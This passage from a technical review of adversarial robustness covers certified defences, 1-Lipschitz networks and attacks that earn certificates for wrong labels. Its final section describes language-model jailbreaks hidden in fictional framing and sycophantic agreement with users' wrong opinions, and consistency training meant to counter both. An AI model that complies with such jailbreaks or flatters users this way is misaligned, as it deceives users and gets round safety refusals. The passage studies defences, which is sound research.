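which falls as the true class's lead over each of the others grows. With two classes, raising the gap by a small amount lowers the loss by 0.12 times that amount at a gap of 2, and by 0.495 times that amount at a gap of 0.02. The pull towards confidence is strongest where confidence is lowest.

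The label loss and the divergence need not conflict if the budget is too small for a perturbed copy to reach the decision boundary. With a budget of 0.1, the worst copy in the example still has a score gap of 1. Multiplying all the scores by five then lowers the label loss from 0.127 to 0.00005 and the divergence from 0.067 to 0.006.

### A large margin in a steep neighbourhood

Margins are no more reliable on their own. This matters for methods that save computation by attacking only some of the training images, since several of them choose the images by margin or loss. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, prove that a point can have as large a margin and as low a loss as you like while its neighbourhood is arbitrarily steep. Their proof uses a classifier with two scores:

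f₁(z) = A − n · u·(z − x₀)  and  f₂(z) = 0

Here u is a unit vector. At the point x₀, the margin is A and the label loss is log(1 + e⁻ᴬ). Moving along u lowers the margin at rate n. With A = 10 and n = 1,000, the loss is about 0.00005, but the label changes after a distance of only 0.01.

However, a steep slope alone does not make the point fragile. If A were also 1,000, the label would hold for a distance of 1. The theorem counts against choosing images by margin or loss. The paper also criticises choosing them by gradient, but the theorem does not support that criticism, because the slope in this example shows up in the gradient at x₀.

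Asante and colleagues instead alter each training image at random, for instance by cropping or flipping it, and divide the change in the logits by the change in the image. They run PGD only on the images with the highest ratios. On CIFAR-10, training with PGD on the top 20% of images gave 38.5% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, compared with 36.1% for using PGD on all of them and 31.9% for choosing images by margin. These figures are low for a ResNet-18, since PGD training did better in Pan and Yao's benchmark, even under the stronger AutoAttack.

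The ratio also leaves out the margin. An image with a slope of 10 and a margin of 20 ranks above one with a slope of 5 and a margin of 0.5, even though the first image's label is safe within a distance of 2 and the second's only within 0.1.

### Guarantees from local slopes

A classifier that is robust on real images may still need steep slopes somewhere. Hein and Andriushchenko describe the ideal robust classifier as nearly constant over large regions, with sharp transitions between the classes. Its global Lipschitz constant reflects only the transitions, which may be far from the image in question. They therefore use the steepest slope within a distance R of the image:

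radius = max over R of min( R, m / L_R )

With several classes, the guarantee uses the smallest m / L_R among the rival classes, where m is the margin and L_R is the bound on the slope within distance R. The guaranteed radius cannot exceed R, because L_R does not bound the slope beyond that distance. Suppose the margin is 2 and the slope is at most 4 within a distance of 0.1, 5 within 0.4, and 10 everywhere. The global bound guarantees a radius of 2/10 = 0.2. Taking R = 0.1 gives 2/4 = 0.5, but the guarantee is capped at 0.1. Taking R = 0.4 gives 2/5 = 0.4, so the guaranteed radius is 0.4.

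Hein and Andriushchenko tested this on networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The local guarantee was always larger than the global one, up to about eight times as large on CIFAR-10. But the computation required grows rapidly as layers are added, because the calculation has to follow almost every path through the network.

They also proposed a penalty on the squared differences between the gradients of the class scores at the training images. Dividing all the scores by 100 would reduce this penalty by a factor of 10,000, so it too depends on the label loss to keep the margins large.

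### Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1

A deep network's slope is easier to limit in advance. Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of two successive layers gives an upper bound for the pair. A linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and ReLU, the usual activation function, has a constant of 1. In an ordinary network, the product is usually far too high. Ten layers that each stretch some vector by a factor of 2 give a bound of 1,024, even if no input is stretched that much at every layer. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain the usual remedy, which is to build every layer with a constant of at most 1, so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1.

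If the list of scores moves no farther than the input in L2 distance, the gap between two scores can change by up to √2 times the distance the input moves, because the scores can move in opposite directions. With a margin of m, the label therefore cannot change within a radius of m/√2, which is about 0.35 for a margin of 0.5. Computing this radius takes one pass through the network instead of the thousands that smoothing needs, and the result has no probability of error.

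The difficulty is to keep the layers from shrinking the signal too much, since that would also shrink the margins. Many designs use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. An ordinary gradient step would leave a matrix no longer orthogonal. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) instead updates each matrix by multiplying it by a small rotation, and once per epoch replaces it with the nearest exactly orthogonal matrix.

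They also replace convolutions, the filters that combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that to preserve all distances, a convolution on a single channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, must simply shift the image and perhaps reverse its sign. LipNeXt therefore mixes neighbouring positions by shifting some of the channels. Hu and colleagues trained networks with one to two billion parameters, compared with at most 32 million in most earlier systems, and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% at an L2 radius of 1.

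### Misconceptions about 1-Lipschitz networks

Networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can represent complicated decisions, although many researchers have assumed they cannot. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) explain why in *Pay attention to your loss*. Any ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its scores by L gives a function with a constant of 1 that makes the same decisions and has the same robustness. The constraint limits how steeply the scores change, but the boundary can still take any shape. They trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 images with random labels, and fitted another to a boundary shaped like a Koch snowflake, an almost fractal curve.

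They attribute part of the networks' poor reputation to the loss. For a two-class network with score f(x) and a label y of +1 or −1, the cross-entropy is

−log σ( τ · y · f(x) ), where σ(a) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵃ)

The temperature τ in the loss is normally 1. The value hardly matters for an ordinary network, which can scale up its own scores during training, but a 1-Lipschitz network can't do this. If two images from different classes are 0.5 apart, it cannot give both a score of more than 0.25 in the right direction, and at that score the loss with τ = 1 is still 0.58.

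Two hypothetical 1-Lipschitz networks tested on ten images can illustrate how τ affects accuracy. Network A gives nine images a score of 1 in the right direction and the tenth a score of 0.5 in the wrong direction. Network B gives all ten a score of 0.3 in the right direction.

| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 100% |
| Guaranteed radius on correct images | 1 | 0.3 |
| Average loss, τ = 1 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
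| Average loss, τ = 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

The default temperature favours the less accurate network with the larger radii, and a temperature of 10 favours the more accurate one. At very low temperatures, only the average score in the right direction matters. Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the best average can be barely better than chance, even when the classes do not overlap. With a well-chosen loss, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the temperature in the same way for networks that label every pixel of an image.

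1-Lipschitz networks can be as accurate as any others, but there is still a trade-off between accuracy and guaranteed radius, which Béthune and colleagues make adjustable.

### Can one classifier be smooth, accurate and robust?

TRADES also lost natural accuracy as its penalty weight rose. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that nothing in the standard image datasets forces this loss. Their theorem assumes that any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, define

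fᵢ(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and choose the class with the smallest value. If an input moves by some distance, its distance to a class changes by no more than that, so each fᵢ has a slope of at most 1/r. A fox picture has a value of 0 for "fox" and at least 2 for every other class. Moving it by less than r leaves the value for "fox" below 1 and all the others above 1. The classifier is therefore smooth, perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r.

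Yang and colleagues tested whether real images meet the assumption by measuring the smallest L-infinity distance between images with different labels. Their datasets included SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet, which uses a subset of the ImageNet classes.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between training images | Usual budget in their tests | Distance divided by budget |
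|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.005 | 36 |
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.031 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.031 | 3.0 |

All the distances are more than twice the budget, as the theorem requires, and the smallest distances from test images to training images of another class are slightly larger. However, Yang and colleagues excluded a handful of noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels from SVHN and Restricted ImageNet. The measurements also cover only the images in these collections, and in other tasks there may be no gap between classes.

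The more serious limitation is that the classifier in the proof requires access to every possible member of each class. *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing* (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) reports that a nearest-neighbour classifier, which can compare a test image only with the training images, gets about 35% of clean CIFAR-10 test images right. The theorem proves that a good classifier exists but gives no way to find it from CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

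### Why trained networks fall short

Yang and colleagues suggest two reasons: some training methods do not make networks smooth enough, and those that do generalise poorly to new images. To estimate the local slope, they searched within the budget around each test image for the altered copy with the largest ratio of output change to input change, then averaged these ratios. The table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. Gradient regularization penalises steep gradients directly, and the version of RST shown uses only labelled images.

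| Training method | Natural accuracy | Accuracy, 10-step PGD | Estimated local slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.8% | 0.0% | 425.7 |
| Gradient regularization | 80.7% | 21.3% | 28.5 |
| RST, λ = 0.5 | 85.1% | 39.6% | 20.7 |
| Adversarial training | 83.5% | 43.5% | 26.2 |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 85.0% | 43.7% | 28.0 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.5% | 48.6% | 13.1 |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 84.7% | 52.3% | 8.1 |

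Smoother networks tend to be more robust, and the ordinary network is by far the steepest. However, the RST network is smoother than the adversarially trained one but less robust. Gradient regularization and TRADES with β = 1 produce almost the same slope, but accuracy under attack is twice as high with TRADES. On MNIST, raising β from 3 to 6 in a small network cut the slope from 7.8 to 2.9 but lowered accuracy under attack from 96.7% to 93.7%.

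These experiments strongly support the second reason. With β = 6, the TRADES network withstood the attack on about 91% of training images but only 48.6% of test images. Dropout narrowed this gap from 43 points to 26 and improved all three measurements in the table. However, adding dropout to adversarial training made the network steeper and slightly less accurate under attack.

Bai and colleagues call the gap between existing methods and what the theorem shows is possible "still huge". They reduce it by averaging the probabilities of an accurate network and a robust one, with weights that a third network adjusts for each image. This works because the robust network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong, so the accurate one can correct many of its mistakes. On CIFAR-100, the combination reached 38.7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 and 85.2% natural accuracy, ten points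 higher than any model then listed on RobustBench.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Another possible obstacle is the size of the network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider n training examples with d input values each and a model with p parameters. If the labels contain some noise and the model fits them more closely than the noise should allow, then its Lipschitz constant is, up to constants and logarithmic factors, at least

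L ≥ √( nd / p )

The proof assumes isoperimetry, meaning that the output of any smooth function stays close to its average on typical inputs. A fixed function with a small L therefore rarely produces both labels, +1 and −1, and the probability that it fits n random labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters of reasonable size can represent roughly eᵖ distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L². Rescaling the outputs to reduce L does not avoid this requirement, because they must match labels of fixed size.

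On CIFAR-10, nd is about 154 million, so a Lipschitz constant near 1 would require about that many parameters. A model with only n = 50,000 parameters would have a constant of at least about 55. But real images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so the effective d is probably much smaller. With this correction, Bubeck and Sellke estimate that ImageNet needs 10 to 100 billion parameters, though they call the discussion "highly speculative". Even the largest LipNeXt networks are well below that range.

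Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, drop the assumption about the data and obtain the weaker bound √(n/p), which leaves open whether about n parameters are enough for some datasets. They also prove that L must grow at least as fast as n^(1/d), regardless of model size. This second bound is uninformative for CIFAR-10, where n^(1/d) is barely above 1, but it rules out a smooth fit when the number of examples is exponentially large in d. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension of the original law to the usual classification losses.

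The version by von Berg and colleagues applies to classifiers directly. They replace the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which rescaling does not change. Under isoperimetry, a classifier again needs about nd parameters to fit noisy data closely and keep this distance large. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the estimated distance grew as they widened the networks, then levelled off. The fully connected CIFAR-10 networks reached only about 50% test accuracy, so they are a poor guide to leading image classifiers.

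All these laws give necessary conditions for fitting the training data. A network that meets them may still fail on new images.

### How much data robustness needs

Prach and Lampert found that network size does not currently limit the performance of 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. Their networks could reach almost perfect certified accuracy on the training images, even at an L2 radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Doubling the number of training images reliably raised certified test accuracy at a radius of 36/255 by about 5%.

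They also constructed a family of problems in which the shortage of data is extreme. Each input has d − 1 large values, all +1 or −1, and one tiny value. The label is a fixed but arbitrary function of the large values, and the sign of the tiny value always matches the label. A classifier can be perfectly accurate using only the tiny value, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, one combination at a time.

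With 50,000 training examples, their construction uses 23 input values. The 22 large ones have about 4.2 million combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. On the others, a learner can only guess once the attacker has erased the tiny value. The classes are well separated, so by Yang and colleagues' theorem, a smooth and perfectly robust classifier exists for every problem in the family, but no training method can find it reliably from so few examples.

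CIFAR-10 has a milder form of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network trained on what remained still reached about 85% test accuracy, using differences too small for a robust classifier to rely on. They then kept the 16 strongest directions together with all those after the 512th. Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy on these images, while 1-Lipschitz training reached only 35% robust accuracy.

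## How can a network be stable and still give the wrong answer?

A network can misclassify a picture and still be very stable around it. Suppose a network gives a picture of a fox probabilities of 0.2 for fox, 0.7 for dog and 0.1 for cat, and gives the same probabilities for every image within the budget. The stability loss is then zero, whether the copy comes from random noise or an attack, but the network classifies all of these images as dog. When robust error is split into natural error and boundary error, the picture counts only towards natural error.

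During training, the label loss penalizes a stable but wrong answer, but a new image has no label, and the outputs don't reveal the error. An operator who checked the answer by running the network on noisy copies of the image would get the same wrong answer each time.

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) describes the extreme case of stability, a classifier that gives every input the same label. On CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the test images, a classifier that always outputs "cat" has 10% natural accuracy and 10% robust accuracy at any perturbation budget. Ordinary networks have lower robust accuracy, about 0% under PGD at 8/255.

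### Classes that touch

Labeling inputs correctly can also lower a classifier's robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues show this with inputs spread evenly along a line from 0 to 1. The labels alternate between negative and positive in stripes of width ε, which is also the furthest the attacker can move an input. With ε = 0.1, there are ten stripes, five of each label.

The perfect classifier follows the stripes and has a natural error of 0. But every point lies within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so an attacker can always change the classifier's answer, and its boundary and robust errors are both 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the points, but its answer never changes, so its boundary error is 0 and its robust error is one half. Training for robust accuracy alone would favour this second classifier. TRADES tends towards the perfect classifier when its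 penalty weight β is very small, and towards the always-positive one when β is very large.

The result depends on how far the attacker can move a point. With a budget of 0.01, the perfect classifier fails on the 18% of points nearest the nine boundaries between stripes. It does better than the constant classifier until the budget reaches about 0.028.

It is debatable whether the perfect classifier fails at all. When an attacker moves a point from 0.05 to 0.12, the point enters a positive stripe, and the classifier correctly answers "positive". Robust error counts this as a mistake because it compares the answer with the original point's label. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that robust accuracy measures stability rather than correctness. If we instead compare each answer with the changed point's true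 label, the ranking of the two classifiers reverses. The perfect classifier has no errors, while an attacker can make the constant classifier wrong from every starting point by moving the point into a negative stripe.

### Changing the true class within the budget

The usual definition of robust accuracy assumes that no change within the budget alters the true class. An attacker can exploit this assumption by changing what the image shows while the network keeps its old answer. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018) introduced the term "invariance-based adversarial example" for such an input.

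Jacobsen and colleagues describe a simple case on MNIST. A classifier first turns each pixel black or white, depending on whether its value is above 0.5. Most pixels in MNIST are already close to 0 or 1, so this hardly affects accuracy, and the classifier withstands most changes smaller than 0.5. But an attacker can add grey strokes of brightness 0.49 that make a 1 look like a 4 to a person. The first step turns these strokes black, so the network receives the same picture as before and gives it the same label.

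They also show that one flaw can make a network too stable in one place and too sensitive in another. The task is to tell points on a sphere of radius 1 from points on a sphere of radius 1.3, in 500 dimensions. A classifier that measures the radius from only 490 of the coordinates is almost perfect on test points. But an attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by enlarging the ten coordinates the classifier ignores, and the answer stays the same. The attacker can also take a point on the outer sphere, shrink the 490 coordinates and enlarge the ten, so that the point stays on that sphere but the answer changes. A test that checks only for changed answers would miss the first problem.

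Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, tested trained networks in a fuller version of this work. They chose MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which networks had become robust to large changes. Their program worked in three steps:

1. Take a test digit, and rotate, shift, stretch or resize training digits of other classes to match it.
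2. Choose the transformed digit that is closest to the test digit.
3. Change the test digit towards it as far as the budget allows.

The researchers limited changes to each image by either L-infinity distance, with a maximum of 0.3 or 0.4, or L0 distance, which counts the pixels that change. For L0, the program grouped the changed pixels into clusters and kept only the clusters needed for a convincing new digit. Successful L0 examples changed about 26 of the 784 pixels on average. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit.

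Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of the people who saw a digit agreed on a new label. People all gave the same label to 98 out of 100 unaltered digits. The table gives the success rate of the automated attack and, for the successful images, how often three networks' labels matched the new human label. Binary-ABS is a published defence that converts pixels to black or white.

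| Change to the digit | Humans give a new label | Ordinary network agrees | Network trained with PGD at 0.3 agrees | Binary-ABS agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | 80% | 56% | 47% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 51% | 16% | 8% |

On every type of change, the robust networks agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. The row for 0.3 rests on only 21 images, so a single image shifts a percentage by about five points. The PGD-trained network's figures for L0 and 0.4 also involve changes outside the budget it was trained to withstand. But when Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with budgets from 0 to 0.4, the networks with larger budgets again agreed with people less often.

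Editing by hand changed the human label of 88% of the digits at a budget of 0.4, but only 26% at 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues tried the hand-made digits on a network proven to keep the correct test label for at least 87% of test images under any change of up to 0.4. The network agreed with people on 12% of these digits. On all 100 automated examples at 0.4, including those that had not changed the human label, it gave the original label 96% of the time and the human label 63%. The proof is correct, but it guarantees the label of the original digit, which is no longer right for many of the altered digits.

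Such a network can still be accurate on ordinary test digits, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to how people prepare datasets. MNIST digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so the test set contains few of the intermediate shapes on which too much stability would cause errors. Cleaning the data also creates clues that are robust but have little to do with meaning. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good clue that a digit is an 8, and changes of up to 0.4 do not easily remove it, but a person would not identify an 8 by how much ink it has.

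Training on rotated and shifted digits as well as perturbed ones made such clues less useful, and the resulting networks agreed with people more often. Those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than an undefended network.

### Why a fixed distance cannot match meaning everywhere

The smallest change that alters an image's true class, ε*, differs from image to image. If the training budget is larger than ε*, the network learns to keep its old answer on some altered images that now show something else. If the budget is smaller, the network may still misclassify altered images that fall outside the budget but show the same thing as before. Both problems can affect one image, because a change that preserves its class may be larger than one that alters it.

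Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change of 19 in L2 distance. Random noise of the same size was invisible. Muthukumar and colleagues changed a picture of a rose hip in four ways, each with an L-infinity distance of 240/255. Noise, blur and stronger colours left it a rose hip, but the fourth change turned it into something else. Since all four distances are equal, no L-infinity budget can include the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

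A better measure of distance could reduce this problem, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one aligned with human labels is as hard as solving the classification task itself. They call a distance aligned if every image of the same class as x is closer to x than any image of another class. Given such a distance, we could label any new image correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and using the label of the closest. An imperfect measure could still be much better than a norm.

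Muthukumar and colleagues propose one that takes direction into account. For an image x and a change δ, it is

threat(x, δ) = max over u of max( 0, δ·u ) / g(x, u)

Here u is a unit vector pointing toward another class, and g(x, u) is the distance from x along u at which the true class changes. Suppose this distance is 20. A change of length 10 along u has a threat of 0.5. A change of the same length that is almost perpendicular to u, with a component of only length 0.2 along u, has a threat of 0.01.

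Nobody knows the true class of every possible image, so the researchers estimate the dangerous directions from training images of other classes. On ImageNet, the measure gave low threat values to noise, blur and compression, and high values to changes of class. It did about as well as DreamSim, a measure based on neural networks and human judgements of similarity. However, adversarial inputs can fool measures based on neural networks too.

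### Certificates for wrong answers

In randomized smoothing, the certified radius depends on how consistently the network classifies noisy copies of an image, and it can consistently give them the wrong class. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, showed that an attacker can cause this on purpose. The attacker chooses a wrong class and changes the image until the network assigns that class to as many of the noisy copies as possible. The method penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, large shifts in colour and differences between the colour channels, but it does not limit the L2 size of the change. The result is usually a smooth pattern of lighter and darker areas, which is large in L2 distance but easy to overlook. One altered picture of a black swan received the label "hook" and a large certified radius.

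Ghiasi and colleagues compared the average certified radius of natural images with that of the attacked ones:

| Dataset | Noise strength σ | Natural images | Attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

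On CIFAR-10, the wrong answers had larger radii at every noise strength, so a user who took a large radius as a sign of a correct answer would often be misled. On ImageNet, this pattern did not hold with stronger noise, but the attack tried only ten of the possible wrong classes.

The certificates are valid. A radius of 0.65 around an attacked image means that the smoothed classifier gives every image within that distance the same label. If it labels the original photograph correctly, the original must be farther away. As *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) points out, a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or adversarial.

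Ghiasi and colleagues found the same problem without smoothing, in networks trained with CROWN-IBP. This method follows the possible effect of a perturbation through each layer to prove that the label cannot change. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, the smaller networks gave correct, certified labels to about 28% of natural images on average, and wrong, certified labels to about 33% of attacked images.

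### Rotations, shifts and new backgrounds

Two images can show the same thing even when their pixel values are far apart. Moving a thin white stroke on a black background one pixel to the side changes some pixel values by nearly 1, more than three times the usual L-infinity limit of 0.3 for MNIST, so a guarantee for all images within 0.3 of the original does not cover the image with the moved stroke.

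*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) tested networks on images rotated by up to 30 degrees and shifted by up to about a tenth of their width. The attacker tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift and succeeded if any of them caused an error. One of the paper's defences drew ten random combinations for each training image and trained on the one with the highest loss.

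| Dataset and training | No change | Random rotation and shift | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, L-infinity adversarial training | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| MNIST, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 99.5% | 99.4% | 97.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity adversarial training | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten rotations and shifts | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |

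L-infinity adversarial training gave almost no protection against rotations and shifts on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST it made the network much more vulnerable to them than ordinary training did. Training directly on rotations and shifts worked far better, so a network can learn to be stable to these changes, but it has to learn this separately. Engstrom and colleagues also found that attacks combining small pixel changes with rotations lowered accuracy by roughly the sum of the two effects.

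Gradient attacks are a poor test of robustness to rotations and shifts. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 200 gradient steps over the angle and shift reduced accuracy to 62.7%, while ten random tries reduced it to 20.1%. The loss has many low peaks as the angle and shift change, and the gradient attack tends to stop at one of them.

A changed background is harder to handle than a rotation, because it can't be described by a few numbers, such as an angle. A picture of a cow on a beach should get the same label as one of a cow in a field, even though most of the pixels differ. A network that relies on the grass to recognize cows may be stable around every picture of a cow in a field and still fail on the beach. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for training on models of natural variation, such as changes in lighting or weather, instead of on small norm-bounded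 perturbations.

### What networks accept as a cat

The failures described so far start from a recognisable picture. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) instead studied, for each class, the set of all possible inputs to which a network gives that class a probability above 0.9. To sample from this set, they started with an image of random noise and followed the gradient until the probability passed 0.9.

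They then measured how many dimensions the samples spread over. Their main measure, the participation ratio, uses the variance λⱼ of the samples along each of their perpendicular principal directions:

participation ratio = ( Σⱼ λⱼ )² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If one of those ten directions has nine times the variance of each of the other nine, the ratio falls to 3.6.

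The ratio was about 10 for the photographs in a CIFAR-10 class, but about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for the inputs that an ordinary network confidently assigned to that class. On ImageNet, the figures were about 20 and more than 130,000, out of 150,528. CLIP gave a similar result, even when the "class" was a string of random letters. Nearly all the sampled inputs looked like noise to a person. Salvatore and colleagues call this gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension.

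One proposed explanation for adversarial examples is that the inputs a network classifies as "cat" spread through almost the whole input space, so every picture of a dog is close to one of them. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had class regions with lower participation ratios, a measure of dimension, and random images lay farther from those regions. The most robust networks still had a ratio of about 250. Only their lowest-dimensional classes, with ratios of roughly 80 to 140, produced samples that people could recognise, such as dogs, deer and horses.

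The participation ratio measures how widely the samples spread, not how much of the space the class fills. The samples start as noise, which varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a network classifies noise as a cat after a tiny change, the samples will be nearly as spread out as the noise. The ratio is therefore closely related to the distance from random images, and their agreement supports the theory less strongly than agreement between two independent tests would. The figure of 10 for photographs describes the cats in one dataset, but people also recognise cats in drawings and noisy pictures. The link between the ratio and robust accuracy is a correlation, since none of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the ratio.

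Whatever the exact dimension, networks give confident answers to a vast range of images that show nothing. A stability penalty on copies of photographs acts only near photographs, so it does not directly control these answers. Applying the penalty to noise images would not help either, because if the network called one of them a cat, the penalty would push it to call the surrounding noise a cat too. Adversarial training seems to reduce the problem indirectly, judging by the robust networks' lower ratios, but even the best of these networks remain far from the figure for photographs.

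### Do small budgets avoid these failures?

Defenders of norm-bounded robustness can reply that some of these examples use unreasonably large budgets. If no change within the budget can alter the true class, neither the stripes nor invariance-based examples can arise within it. Yang and colleagues found that the gaps between classes in standard datasets were at least three times the usual budgets. They accept that some dogs may look like cats, but argue that such pictures are rare enough to be missing from the test sets, so a network should be able to achieve both high accuracy and robustness on those sets.

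However, the images in a dataset can be farther apart than the classes people see. The closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart, more than twice the budget of 0.3, so MNIST counts as separated. Yet Tramèr and colleagues changed the label people gave to 21 of 100 digits with changes within that budget. The altered digits were not in MNIST, but people could still read them.

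The usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 is much smaller. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested whether it preserves the true class. Their best network had 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, so it misclassified 2,629 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images. An image counted as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, or about 7% of the test set. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network. In the others, they usually could not make out a clear object.

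A perfectly robust network would give the original label to all 727 images, and people would disagree with it on many of them. Removing them from the test raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%. The study is small and the researchers did the labelling themselves, so the exact share is uncertain. Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated from their training runs that robust accuracy on this test would level off near 90% regardless of computing power and data, which is close to their estimate of 90.5% for people.

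Small budgets therefore avoid most, but not all, class-changing images on CIFAR-10. Networks trained with small budgets can also still become too stable. On MNIST, even networks trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed with people less often than an undefended network did on the digits altered by 0.3 or more. Even when there is a gap between the classes, a network may be unable to learn to use it. On the problems that Prach and Lampert constructed, any learning method's average robust accuracy is below 51%.

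A smaller budget does not remove the other failures, because they do not depend on the attacker changing the true class. A network that labels a fox as a dog everywhere within 8/255 of the image also does so within 2/255, and a small-radius certificate can hold for that wrong label. Rotated objects, new backgrounds and images of pure noise fall outside small and large budgets alike.

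## Does the same training work for language models?

Text has no good equivalent of pixel distance. Adding "not" to a question adds only three letters but reverses its meaning, while a long, irrelevant preamble may leave the meaning unchanged. Consistency training, the language-model counterpart of stability training, therefore uses pairs of prompts with the same request, one plain and one with an addition that should not affect the answer.

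Most of the research concerns two kinds of additions to a prompt. If the user mentions a wrong opinion, many models agree with it, a behavior called sycophancy. In a jailbreak, the user surrounds a harmful request with misleading text, such as a fictional setting, and the model may comply when it would normally refuse. In both cases the model already behaves well on the prompt without the addition, so its answer to that prompt can serve as the training target.

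People choose which additions to the prompt to train on, instead of setting a perturbation budget. No ε limits what an attacker may write, and there is no projection step to return a prompt to a permitted set.

### Training on the model's own plain answer

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the most widely used method, known as BCT. They wanted to stop models from constructing arguments for whatever answer the prompt hinted at. The method has three steps:

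1. Ask the model a question without a hint and record its answer y, including any reasoning.
2. Add a hint towards one of the answer options, chosen at random.
3. Train the model to give the recorded answer to the question with the hint.

The loss is the usual one for language models, summed over the tokens of the recorded answer:

L = −Σₜ log p( yₜ | altered prompt, y₁ … yₜ₋₁ )

Like the original stability loss, the training doesn't need correct labels. Some of the hints are right, because a model trained only on wrong hints could learn to avoid the suggested option instead of ignoring the hint.

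Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs. They measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the prompt hinted at that answer than when it didn't. On question sets not used in training, this difference fell from 23% to 3%. It fell to 16% in a control model trained on plain prompts with plain answers, so some of the improvement came from further training on the model's own output.

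Chua and colleagues also tested eight biases that the training had not included. The average excess fell from 43% to 27%, compared with 38% for the control. It fell from 36% to 10% when an example in the prompt contained a wrong answer, but only from 67% to 59% when the prompt contained a flawed argument. The model's tendency to change its preference when two options swapped places barely changed, from 51% to 49%. They suggest that this last bias is harder to remove because the prompt contains no biasing text to ignore. Training with a single wording of the hint, rather than many paraphrases, reduced the untrained biases by about 20% instead of 37%.

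### Matching internal activations

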